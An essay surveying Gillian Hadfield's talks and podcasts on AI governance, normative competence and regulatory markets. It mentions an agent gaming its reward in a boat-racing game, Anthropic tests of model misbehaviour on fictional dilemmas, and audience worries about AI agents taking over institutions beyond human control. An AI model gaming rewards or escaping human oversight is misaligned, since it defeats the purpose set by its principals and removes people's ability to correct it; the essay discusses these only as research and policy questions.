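# Gillian Hadfield's talks, interviews and podcasts on AI alignment and governance

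## Hadfield's background and her early case for overseeing frontier AI

Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Since 2017 she has argued in lectures, podcasts and panel discussions that people who want artificial intelligence (AI) to behave well should study how human groups get their members to behave well, which they do mostly through shared rules and institutions that settle what the rules mean. She also tells governments that they lack the means to oversee AI and need to start building them.

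Hadfield earned a law degree (1988) and a doctorate in economics (1990) at Stanford. Her published curriculum vitae lists a thesis on long-term contracts and, among her first articles, one on franchising and "incomplete contracts". An incomplete contract cannot state what to do in every situation, so outside rules and norms fill the gaps. For example, a franchise agreement may have to last for years, and no lawyer can list every dispute that will come up in that time, so courts and trade customs resolve the ones the contract doesn't cover.

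The idea carried over to AI. In AIhub's *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (2025), recorded at a conference in 2024, she and her interviewer discuss a common example from AI research, in which a program learning a boat-racing game with the score as its reward went round in circles instead of winning the race. An economist would see this as a badly written contract and try to write a better one. That works for a single game, but Hadfield argues that nobody can do it for everything, because "you can never design it perfectly".

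Alignment means making an AI system behave as it should. In an interview with RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research arm, Hadfield framed it as whether the machine is doing what humans want it to do. That leaves open which humans. She told AIhub that she had recently heard Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, define alignment as doing what the designer or owner intended. She thinks that version is close to ordinary engineering, since nobody will buy a system that doesn't do what the buyer wants. The harder cases involve other people, because an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks such as buying, selling or contracting on its own, affects people who never chose to deal with it.

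Hadfield came to AI late in her career. She studied access to justice, or why ordinary people so rarely get legal help, and sat on a Utah task force on regulatory reform. Her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) argues, as LawNext's *Gillian Hadfield on Redesigning Our Legal Systems* (2019) summarises it, that the global digital economy has made law too expensive, too complicated and too remote from people's needs. In 2018 she moved from the University of Southern California to the University of Toronto, partly to work with computer scientists, and from 2019 to 2023 she directed its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. She moved to Johns Hopkins in 2024. Both her sons studied computer science, and one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is an alignment researcher and a frequent co-author. She calls them her "secret weapon" because she could ask them every stupid question she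 had.

Three other roles are relevant when judging Hadfield's arguments. From 2018 to 2023 she was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and during that time she told audiences that governments could not see enough of what such companies were doing. She is a part-time visiting researcher at Google. Since 2025 she has also been a senior adviser to Fathom, which her website biography describes as a non-profit with which she promotes better AI policy. These roles don't make her arguments wrong, but when she vouches for the good intentions of people inside the labs, as she often does, she is talking about people she has worked with.

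### What she thought was wrong with regulation before ChatGPT

By 2021, Hadfield had firm doubts about the state's ability to regulate AI. She said in Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law* that nobody knows which AI laws to pass or how to write them, and that a law about today's technology would be out of date within a year. She also said legislators would lack much of the information they need, because private companies build most AI and protect it with patents, trade secrets and employment rules.

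Her favourite illustration came from libraries. In the early days of the web, people expected to find things online the way they found them in print, and Yahoo hired thousands of people to read web pages and sort them into categories. Then two computer scientists, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, solved the problem in a way no librarian had thought of. If librarians had controlled their profession the way lawyers control theirs, she said, they would have kept Page and Brin out. The example is slightly awkward for someone who wants to rein in big technology companies, since Page and Brin went on to found one. Hadfield was applying her old argument against the lawyers' monopoly to the people who make regulation. Her remedy was a market in regulation itself, which she calls regulatory markets.

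She presented her case to a general audience in a TEDxToronto talk in March 2021. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's write-up, *How do we build trust in the age of Big Tech?*, quotes her as saying that markets and the rules that govern them had gone "wildly out of balance". Her evidence was the American antitrust case against Microsoft, which by her account took nearly two decades to resolve. Microsoft settled the 1998 suit with the federal government within four years, and the case lasted two decades only by counting the earlier investigations and the court supervision that ran until 2011. The inventions she asked for were modest, such as an app that reads privacy contracts for the user.

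Later that year she appeared on the podcast *Towards Data Science*. The episode description on Podchaser, which does not quote her, gives the subject as the faulty definitions of AI, privacy and explainability in new laws. In *Explanation and justification*, Hadfield argues that people affected by a system's decision need to know whether it is justifiable under the rules and norms of their society, not just how the system reached it. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, gains little from a list of the variables a bank's model used if nobody can say whether the bank was entitled to use them.

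Her earlier examples were search engines, privacy and antitrust, and she did not single out the largest models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led her to focus more specifically on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### The pause letter and existential risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop developing more powerful systems for six months. Hadfield signed it, and on 11 May she explained why on *The Agenda*, a current-affairs programme on the Ontario broadcaster TVO. The Rotman School of Management, where she also taught, published a condensed version of the discussion. The other guests were Jérémie Harris of Gladstone AI, who took the danger of extinction seriously, and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who called the letter "a piece of hysteria".

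She said she signed so that people would have this kind of conversation, not because she thought it essential to stop. She did not believe the world was on a precipice. That is an odd reason to sign a letter whose one concrete demand was a pause, and her signature does not indicate support for one. She wanted the public to take over decisions that the labs were making internally: how to train a model, when to release it, to whom, and with what limits.

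She was just as lukewarm about the scenario most people associate with the letter, saying she did not think the risk lay in a "rogue AI" that develops its own goals and sets out to kill everyone. She worried more about what happens to financial, economic and social systems, in which software already trades shares and screens job applicants, as more autonomous agents join in. Four months later, on a panel transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), she called these "system collapse risks" and said she spent far more time on them than on extinction. But she is not a sceptic about extreme risk. On *The Agenda* she defended the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about the dangers. She took him to be saying that there was too much uncertainty to race ahead. In 2024 she, Hinton and some two dozen others co-wrote a *Science* article, "Managing extreme AI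 risks amid rapid progress".

Domingos also argued that if AI will help to cure cancer, delaying it will cause deaths. Hadfield agreed about the benefits but replied that medical research is itself regulated, with clinical trials and rules about which drugs reach patients. He rejected the comparison, arguing that drug approval also causes deaths and that regulating AI is like regulating quantum mechanics. A government can sensibly regulate planes or nuclear plants, he said, but not the science they share. She never fully answered this objection. Her nearest answer was that societies took about fifty years to build the rules that now govern cars, and she thinks they won't have that long with a general-purpose technology that can do a lawyer's week of work in minutes. That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't settle whether to regulate the model or its uses. Her proposal that year favored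 regulating the model.

### A national registry for large models

She gave the political reason for it in *Gillian Hadfield on the Democratic Deficit in AI*, an August 2023 interview with the Rockefeller Foundation. She argued that AI is already governed, but only by people who work for the companies that build it. She doesn't blame the engineers for following their incentives, and she has little patience with telling companies to "be more ethical". She wants different institutions, and the "minimum" is an office that always knows who is building a powerful model.

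Hadfield set out the design in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a commentary written with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. It starts with a threshold that a government would define by capabilities and by size, for example the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the computing power used in training. The three suggested a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so the rule would cover the next generation of models and leave almost everyone else alone.

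Any developer above the threshold would have to register. In the United States, the registry could start as a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The developer would confidentially describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. A developer that gave an inadequate or deceptive account would face substantial penalties, at minimum the loss of its registration.

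That loss would matter because the last part of the plan would make it illegal for anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model. Only developers would have to register, but every business customer would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield usually compares this to registering companies and cars. A corporation has to give the state an address and the name of someone responsible before it can do business, and nobody sees this as a judgement on its products.

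A government could use the registry to see who is at the frontier, enforce the export controls and weapons laws it already has, and train a staff who understand the technology. At Brookings, Hadfield put more weight on what she called levers. If officials decided that a certain user or foreign state should not have a model, they could make withholding it a condition of staying registered. She also wanted large data centres to register and officials to track the most powerful chips. A government could then deny a criminal group the machines it needs, which works better than telling criminals not to build something. That December, in *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Hadfield (2023) told a workshop of alignment researchers that she wanted to talk about off switches, a long-standing technical topic among them, but as "a governance solution".

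A licence requires a developer to meet standards before it may act, as a hospital must before it admits patients, whereas registration at first requires only disclosure. Hadfield expects licensing to come eventually, but she told the Brookings audience that nobody yet knew which standards to impose and that governments should not jump straight to licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which lists her among its two dozen authors, also discusses licensing, with a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

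Registration and licensing differ less than the commentary suggests. Once using an unregistered model is a crime and officials can attach conditions to registration, they hold most of the power of a licensing authority, and they can add the standards later. Hadfield is fairly open about this, calling the registry a "seed crystal" for a future agency. Someone who opposes that agency therefore has good reason to oppose the registry.

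The objection she heard most directly was that governments would learn nothing new from the registry. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, made it at Brookings just before her panel. Training ChatGPT took about 25,000 very expensive chips, he said, and so few organisations can manage it that "we basically know what companies are doing this". Hadfield replied that she didn't think we really do, and that open-source models were changing the picture anyway. She had given a better answer earlier in the session, that knowing a company is training a model is different from knowing what data went into it and which tests it has passed. Outsiders knew such things about GPT-3 but no longer know them about the biggest models, and Lieu's point doesn't address that loss of information.

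Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected on different grounds. He counted 434 federal agencies in the United States, said that those responsible for medicines, cars, aircraft and consumer protection were already regulating AI in their own fields, and questioned the need for another layer. Hadfield conceded much of this, but replied that no existing body covers systems that act autonomously in markets, and that the older tools cannot keep up with technology this fast and this hidden. A registry, she argued, would lay the groundwork for regulation without yet constraining anybody. Thierer said he was "all right with certain types of registration", so their views on the registry itself were fairly close.

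He also raised two difficulties that she did not answer in the few minutes remaining. He saw no sensible metric for the threshold, and he asked how the US government would control a model like Falcon-180B, which the United Arab Emirates had just released for anyone to download. The ban on using unregistered models formally covers foreign ones too, but a person who downloads a free model has no supplier to ask for a certificate. This seems to be the weakest part of the scheme.

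She was still making the case in April 2024 on the University of Toronto podcast *What Now?*, where she appeared with Roger Grosse, a Toronto computer scientist who had worked at Anthropic. The episode page has a summary and one quotation from her, in which she says that no technology this powerful has ever before developed almost entirely inside private companies. At Brookings she had gone further and called AI probably the first technology in history that academics cannot reproduce in their own laboratories. That is too strong, since no university can reproduce a leading chip factory either, but her practical complaint about visibility still holds. Later that year, *AI Model Registries* (2024), a report by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in full. Under its proposal, developers would have to file commercial and safety information before releasing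 a model to the public.

Lawmakers have since adopted parts of this. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once the computing used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, according to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

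## Talks on why alignment is social

A registry lets a government see who is building a powerful model, but it doesn't control how the model behaves. Hadfield addressed that problem in a 2025 talk to AI researchers called "Alignment is social". She gave it in July at a workshop on human feedback at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver, then at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in California, and in October as a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montreal. COLM's *Keynotes and Panel* (2025) has the same abstract as ICML's programme, so the argument probably changed little between July and October. The FAR.AI version has a transcript, which includes about nineteen minutes of questions.

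### Ratings and written constitutions

Developers commonly use two methods to align language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) objects that both methods treat values as things that already exist, in people's heads or in a document, and that a developer can extract and put into a model. Collecting ratings from a wider range of people doesn't satisfy her either, because she doesn't think a group's rules are the sum of its members' preferences.

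In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an undated profile from the fellowship programme that supports her research, Hadfield makes a more specific complaint about ratings. She and her colleagues asked some people whether a picture showed an outfit with short sleeves, and others whether the same outfit broke a rule against short sleeves. People were less likely to say the outfit broke the rule than to say it had short sleeves. If a company collects the factual kind of label and then uses it to enforce the rule, it will probably be stricter than the people it asked would be. This seems a better argument than the general one because it predicts a measurable error.

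Hadfield objects that a constitution cannot interpret itself. Phrases like "due process" are deliberately vague so that the text can outlive its writers. Courts give such phrases meaning, using rules about who may argue, what counts as evidence and how nine judges settle a disagreement. She told AI2050 about fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders resolve disputes. Her team described a case in which the elders order a goat thief to hand over three goats, and asked people whether they would help the victim collect them. People felt much less obliged to help if the elders had not announced their meeting in all the villages. The team was still analysing the data when she spoke, but the finding fits her view that people enforce a ruling partly because of how the elders reached it.

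Hadfield's example for AI audiences is Gemini, Google's chatbot, which drew German soldiers of 1943 who were not all white men. Google's developers had tried to put a value into the model, and the model applied it where it made no sense. Hadfield doesn't think any human designer would have done this. A designer would either have a good reason or ask what the picture was for, and whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, who cast non-white actors as America's founders in the musical *Hamilton*. On its own, the case shows only a badly written instruction, which Google could correct, so her argument also depends on the claim that there will always be another such case, as there is with any incomplete contract.

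She also told the FAR.AI audience that if there is a constitution behind Claude, Anthropic's model, "it's a secret constitution". That was wrong, because Anthropic had published the principles it used for Claude in May 2023. It released a much longer constitution in January 2026. She is right that companies keep much of the rest of their training confidential.

Anthropic has since tested how well training on written principles generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, while training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This counts against Hadfield's claim that the approach isn't robust, at least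 in its strong form, because explaining principles changed behaviour in situations quite unlike the training. But the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as misbehaviour, so the result doesn't address who should decide when people disagree. And in December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote, in a piece on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hadfield would have predicted that, but her explanation, that the models lack any connection to live institutions, is only one of several possible ones.

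### Berries, elders and punishment

Her alternative starts with two people, one who collects water and one who collects berries. Each gets better with practice, and together they have more than if each did both jobs. But nobody will spend the day picking berries unless they are confident of getting some water. So a group that wants the benefits of specialisation needs rules, for example that everyone contributes and that anyone in camp when the food arrives may eat.

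Somebody then has to say what the rules mean. In a small band, members work this out in conversation round the fire, and the answers settle into a predictable pattern. This gets harder as the group grows. In her interview with AIhub, Hadfield imagines a bow maker who has stopped making bows and now supervises apprentices. The group has always disapproved of people who sit under a tree while others work, and it has to decide whether he is one of them. Eventually the members start looking to a particular source for the answer, perhaps the elders and later a court. Hadfield calls such a source a classification institution, because it sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. Her wider term, normative infrastructure, covers all the norms, processes and institutions by which a group settles and enforces what is acceptable, including the way co-workers argue about who left the milk out.

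The last part is punishment. She asks why people who have suffered no harm themselves bother to criticise, boycott or exclude a wrongdoer, and how they all come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms ask why people comply. *Normative Modules* (2024) presents the model she built with the political scientist Barry Weingast. An institution labels every behaviour "punishable" or "not punishable", and the labels are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. The order is stable when most members mostly comply. On this account, the elders or the Supreme Court have authority only because each member expects the others to follow them in deciding whom to punish, and a member who doesn't join in may be punished too.

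If this is right, values result from many people's behaviour and change when that behaviour changes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her September 2020 seminar, *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, gives a simple example. The law requires drivers to stop at a red light, but someone who sees car after car run the light on an empty road at night may reasonably conclude that people there accept it.

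Hadfield wants AI systems to have normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts and what it punishes. She told the FAR.AI audience that any of them could do this in any human community at any point in history. This is generous to humans, since people who move abroad often find it hard, though most manage eventually.

### The robot and the vase

Hadfield's most frequent example of what competence adds comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by AI researchers. Engineers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and it gets good at it. After deployment, a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its training concerned vases. A person paid a dollar a box to do the same job would walk round the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either. According to Hadfield, the worker imagines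 what would happen if they broke it. The employer might dock the damage from their pay or fire them, and the neighbours might think them an idiot and stop recommending them for jobs or inviting them to parties. In effect, the worker adds a term to the contract by thinking about the institutions around it.

She told the story differently in an earlier Foresight Institute seminar, *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*. James Risberg's undated notes on it are a summary rather than a transcript. In the notes, the robot meets an unspecified obstacle, and the worker asks what an "impartial spectator" would think, which is Adam Smith's name for the neutral observer whom people imagine judging them. By 2025, employers, courts and neighbours with the power to punish had replaced the spectator in the example. The underlying theory is much the same, since she also told the Foresight audience that third-party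 punishment, from jail to a raised eyebrow, is what makes human societies distinctive. But she used the story then to show AI builders that a contract depends on the norms around it, and she now uses it to ask them to build something.

Hadfield wants institutions that a machine can consult. Courts are too slow for software that makes thousands of decisions an hour, and the software may not be able to interpret much of what people pick up from gossip. She compares the solution to a plug adapter. It might be a store of past judgments, or a service that an AI system could query in the middle of a task to find out whether an action is acceptable. She also proposes citizen juries, in which ordinary people assess whether a system's behaviour is acceptable. ICML's *Alignment is social* describes them as "true jury procedures for democratic human oversight". In the AI2050 profile she suggests that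 a model which is unsure might "quickly pull together a little jury", and the context suggests that this jury could consist of other models. Unlike a citizen jury, a jury of models would not give the public a say. At FAR.AI she skipped the slides on juries and said only that her group was thinking about how to do it at scale, so this is the least developed part of the plan.

Hadfield also wants to train models on what makes a justification acceptable in a given community, such as consistency with earlier judgments. She draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's idea that reasoning evolved for exchanges in which people have to justify themselves to others. For example, someone who skipped the berry picking expects to be asked where the berries are and prepares a justification. One worry is that this training would produce models that are good at excuses. Mercier and Sperber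 hold that people's first reasons are lazy and self-serving and that it takes other people's criticism to improve them, so much would depend on who criticises the models' reasons during training.

The vase story has two weaknesses. First, it leaves out motive. The worker cares about the job and the party, but a robot that correctly predicts everyone's disapproval still needs a reason to care about it, and its designers have to supply one. Second, the example is dated, because a robot that runs on a current language model has been trained on plenty of text about people who break things and would very probably go round the vase. A better test would use rules that no model could have read about.

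### Silly rules, and whether AI can learn them

Hadfield has studied silly rules, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a dress code or a taboo on a harmless food. Groups enforce these rules as seriously as useful ones. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Hadfield, investigated why in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They put learning agents in a simulated world where they foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect late, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished it immediately. The researchers then added a second taboo, on a safe berry. The group's overall returns rose further, even though agents were now also punishing each other for eating good food.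 Their explanation is that the pointless rule helped agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general, including the useful one.

In the 2020 seminar, Hadfield had given another reason, that silly rules carry information. Members who see others still enforcing a trivial custom learn that the group's order is holding, and they get an early warning if the enforcement stops. Both explanations may be true, but a simulation can show only that such effects are possible, not how much of any real dress code they explain.

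Silly rules are useful for testing AI because nobody can guess them. At FAR.AI, Hadfield said her lab was testing whether a newcomer could discover a community's silly rule when the community shares its reasoning only with those who follow the rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-authored, reported the results in October 2026. The researchers had AI agents debate exam questions and gave each community one of 48 rules, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". A newcomer that broke the rule got "No response." and lost the benefit of the others' answers. Newcomers that had only a memory of past debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component that looked specifically for norms helped a lot, but unevenly.

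The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied those too. Copying everything is sensible when it does no harm, so Wynn and colleagues made it a handicap by limiting answers to 200 words and having members do things like write a sonnet first. Children in similar experiments stop copying useless actions once it hurts them to do so. The AI agents kept copying and ran out of room. With the strongest model in the norm-finding component, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

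*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also co-written by Hadfield, tested the same ability in simulated places such as a café or a post office, with 50 arbitrary norms such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. The newcomer could break a norm, but a red X then marked it for everyone to see. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm. The researchers then froze its belief about the norm and gave it new errands.

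| Who was tested | Errands done with no violation |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human result on each of 25 norms | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed the errands 95.7% of the time, so the norms were the hard part. The human figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it is a poor guide to how an average person would do. Human participants reported learning largely from watching others, whereas the models learned mostly from their own penalties. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief about the norm while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without being penalised. Fine-tuning a small model raised its score on unfamiliar norms from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

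These results support Hadfield's claim that competence is a separate skill that current training doesn't provide, although AI companies had already released stronger models by the time *NormGym* appeared. But the 90.7% result supports her opponents, because it suggests that stating a rule works quite well when somebody can state it. Her case therefore depends on how many important rules nobody can write down. Neither study tests her proposal for machine-readable institutions, because neither gave its newcomers anything like elders or a court to consult.

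### What audiences objected to

A listener at FAR.AI asked whether people already carry a model of their society's institutions, which developers could extract with ratings. Hadfield agreed that they do, but said the model goes out of date, citing how quickly norms about masks changed during COVID. An AI system that had learned the old norms would still need what she called sensors for the current ones. I think this concedes a good deal. If ratings give a fair snapshot of a group's norms, the remaining problems are that the snapshot gets old and that some groups are missing, and a company could reduce both by asking more people more often. But it could not survey every workplace and club, and an agent will encounter many of them.

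Another listener, worried about the whole proposal, argued that institutions depend on people to run them, which limits how far they can drift from what people want. If AI agents take over that work, the institutions could stop answering to humans at all, or whoever controls the most agents could gain power over everyone else. Hadfield replied that aligning AI with institutions is different from letting it take part in them, and that she would start with human institutions in control. But she accepted much of the worry. Americans gave corporations legal rights, including a right to free speech that they use to influence elections, and she thinks that was a mistake. She also said that agents that run businesses, such as one given $100,000 to trade, may eventually want representation.

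Her distinction is hard to reconcile with her own theory. She says a competent agent must know what to punish as well as what to do, and at FAR.AI she wondered whether agents should boycott a company that discriminates in hiring. If norms are whatever the members of a group reliably enforce, an agent that joins a boycott helps make them, even if it never votes or sits on a jury. According to the Foresight Institute notes, she acknowledged a milder version of the problem when she said that once most cars drive themselves, she will learn less about her neighbours from how they drive.

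Kumar Kshitij Patel, who interviewed Hadfield for AIhub, suspected a "humanistic fallacy". He asked why AI should copy the way human societies work, since that might lose the strengths of algorithms or build in human faults such as lying. He also asked whether anyone could prove that alignment is impossible without normative infrastructure. Hadfield replied that she wasn't claiming human ways are good, but that people won't admit someone to their club who can't follow its rules, because that would wreck the club. She added that a community of only AI agents would probably invent rules too, if they gained from specialising and trading. She didn't offer a proof that normative infrastructure is necessary, or address the point about lying, which matters because some groups tolerate a fair amount of it.

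Her answer also depends on agents needing one another, because rules arise among agents that do. She recalled telling AI safety researchers around 2016 that if the technology led to a single superintelligence, "we're cooked", since it would have no reason to respond to humans. She has acknowledged that her approach therefore offers little against the scenario that worried those researchers most.

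That leaves the question of bad communities. Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor, interviewed Hadfield on his podcast, *Ethical Machines*, in May 2026. His episode description, which doesn't quote her, says they disagreed over whether the capacity she describes is ethical or merely prudential. A prudential agent works out what will get it into trouble and avoids it, while an ethical one can also conclude that the community is wrong. Hadfield's remarks elsewhere put her closer to the prudential side. She told AIhub that morality "is a classification scheme and we coordinate on that", and on this view an agent in a cruel community would learn to punish whomever the community punishes. At FAR.AI, she agreed that there are terrible communities and called that "the human problem". She thinks it would be undemocratic for researchers to pick the good values for everyone. That is a fair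 objection to letting labs choose, but a lab also makes a choice when it releases an agent that can fit in anywhere, and the people a cruel community punishes would have no say in it.

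## Podcasts on regulatory markets and California's SB 813

Hadfield wants elected governments, rather than AI labs, to choose values for everyone. But she thinks governments are bad at turning those choices into technical rules. Her solution is a regulatory market, in which government sets the required outcomes and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

Hadfield explained regulatory markets at length in *Private Governance*, a nearly two-hour episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from July 2025. Nathan Labenz hosted, and the other guest was Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, the non-profit Hadfield advises. Fathom was then sponsoring SB 813, a California bill that grew out of her idea. In February 2026, she and Freedman discussed regulatory markets again with Kevin Frazier on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman, 2026), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare.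 The episode description doesn't quote her, but Labenz had already raised with her the criticisms it lists: a race to the bottom, catastrophic risk, and the interaction with liability.

### Why she wants a market

Hadfield thought, as she had in 2021, that lawmakers are too slow and know too little about AI. She added that statutes and court opinions have grown longer and take longer to produce, so lawmakers rarely fix them. In the twentieth century governments made up for what they didn't know by bringing in chemists and biologists, but she thought AI was moving too fast for that to work. Markets are good at gathering scattered information, so she wanted investors to fund work on how to regulate AI, as they already fund work on building it.

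She is not arguing for deregulation. She told Labenz there is "no such thing as a free market" and gave the end of the Soviet Union as an example. Economists expected markets to flourish once the state gave up control of industry. By her account they didn't, because the new countries lacked legal systems that could enforce contracts and property rights.

Hadfield proposed regulatory markets before ChatGPT, in her 2017 book, as a way to regulate a fast-moving global economy in general. In December 2019 she and Jack Clark applied the idea to AI safety in a preprint. Clark was then policy director at OpenAI, and Hadfield was on contract there. He now works at Anthropic, which he co-founded and which the scheme would regulate. The two published a longer version as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*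 (Hadfield, 2026) proposes regulatory markets alongside registers for frontier models and for AI agents.

The *Jurimetrics* article also objects on democratic grounds to how technical rules are written. Governments that can't write these rules tend to leave them to standards bodies, where industry experts do most of the work. Hadfield and Clark accept this for steam boilers, because everyone agrees on the goal of preventing explosions. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also published a document on AI bias that offers statistical measures for something courts decide by legal argument. The public can't easily access these standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

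### From smokestacks to licensed regulators

On the podcast, Hadfield explained regulatory markets using the example of a factory smokestack. Under 1970s-style regulation, the government tells the factory which scrubber to install. Under performance-based regulation, the government limits how much pollution may leave the smokestack and lets the factory decide how to meet the limit. A regulatory market keeps the limit but takes the choice of method away from the factory, which must hire a regulator from an approved list. To get on the list, a regulator has to show the government that its methods keep pollution under the limit. The regulator then sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.

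For AI, the government could set a numerical target, such as an accident rate, or a principle, such as taking reasonable precautions against harm. The regulator could use software as its method. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator that takes data directly from self-driving cars and uses machine learning to find behaviour that makes accidents more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives are supposed to work. Suppose a government caps driverless cars at 2 injury crashes per million miles and licenses two regulators, Alder and Birch. Alder collects live driving data from its clients and orders changes to their software. Birch runs a track test twice a year and charges much less.

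| Invented figures for one year | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee per client | $3 million | $1 million |
| Miles driven by clients | 50 million | 40 million |
| Injury crashes | 70 | 104 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Birch's clients have exceeded the ceiling. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government can attach conditions to Birch's licence, suspend it or revoke it. Suppose the government gives Birch six months to improve, nothing changes, and it revokes the licence. Birch loses its business, and its clients must sign with Alder or stop operating. Because Birch could see this coming, it had a reason to be strict even with the companies that pay it.

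Even this simple case has difficulties. Suppose a single client had 60 of Birch's 104 crashes, in only 10 million miles. Without that client, Birch's rate would be about 1.5, well under the ceiling. Birch would probably be right to drop the client, but it could improve its figures just as much by taking only clients whose cars stay on quiet suburban streets. Revoking Birch's licence would also give Alder a monopoly, so a government with only two regulators will be reluctant to do it. Hadfield and Clark partly foresee this, saying that each field needs enough business to support several regulators and that governments might have to limit any one regulator's share.

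The example also gives Alder no reason to go below 1.4. The article states that regulators compete on cost and efficiency, not on quality, because they all have to meet the same target. On the podcast, though, Hadfield promised a "race to the top" under a different target. The government would demand state-of-the-art protection, so a regulator that found a better method would have an interest in telling officials that its rivals were behind. That could keep raising the standard, but officials would have to judge rival methods, which is much harder than counting crashes.

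Besides the registry, Hadfield sees private regulators as a way to find out what happens inside the labs. She expects them to learn more than officials can. Companies already share secrets with business partners under contract, and she thinks they would do the same with a private regulator, which could refuse to certify any company that withheld information. The government could then demand results from the regulator.

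### How good the precedents are

Neither guest claimed that the full model exists anywhere. Hadfield's closest example was medical devices, where she recalled that five countries share a list of approved auditors and a manufacturer that passes one audit can sell in all five. This is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, run by Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. She described the structure correctly, but passing the audit is not enough to sell in all five countries, because the company must still satisfy each country's rules for the device itself. The audit covers a manufacturer's quality controls, and American regulators accept it in place of their own routine inspections.

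She also cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. As she said, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA and approves its rules. This makes FINRA a good precedent for delegating regulation under public supervision. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it was formed in 2007 by merging two private regulators, so it is a poor precedent for competition between regulators. The device auditors are a better one, since manufacturers can choose among them.

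Freedman added two examples. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on electrical goods across America, began with the fear of fire at a nineteenth-century world's fair. About a century later, lawmakers were writing its standards directly into law. He doesn't think we can wait that long with AI. He had also run Colorado's introduction of legal cannabis. Officials there didn't foresee the problems with edibles, but they coped because they could keep revising the rules.

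### Objections and replies

Labenz had worked in financial services before the 2008 crisis and had seen the credit rating agencies become, in his view, worthless. He asked why AI companies wouldn't simply pick the most permissive regulator. Hadfield replied that the government had created demand for ratings but had shielded the agencies from liability and hadn't overseen them. That is roughly right, although Congress gave the SEC some authority over the agencies in 2006, without letting it regulate the substance of ratings. But the agencies were also paid by the firms they rated, and in her scheme AI companies would pay their regulators too. Her defence therefore depends on government supervision, and she said that the system is "only as good as" the government's ability to supervise it. Freedman added that officials should check whether a regulator can afford to turn clients away, because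 one that has to certify four labs out of five to survive will find a way to certify them.

This seems a reasonable answer where officials can count results, such as car crashes. Supervising a few regulators is also easier than supervising every lab. The approach works much less well for bioweapons, because a lax regulator and a strict one would both have perfect records until the first disaster.

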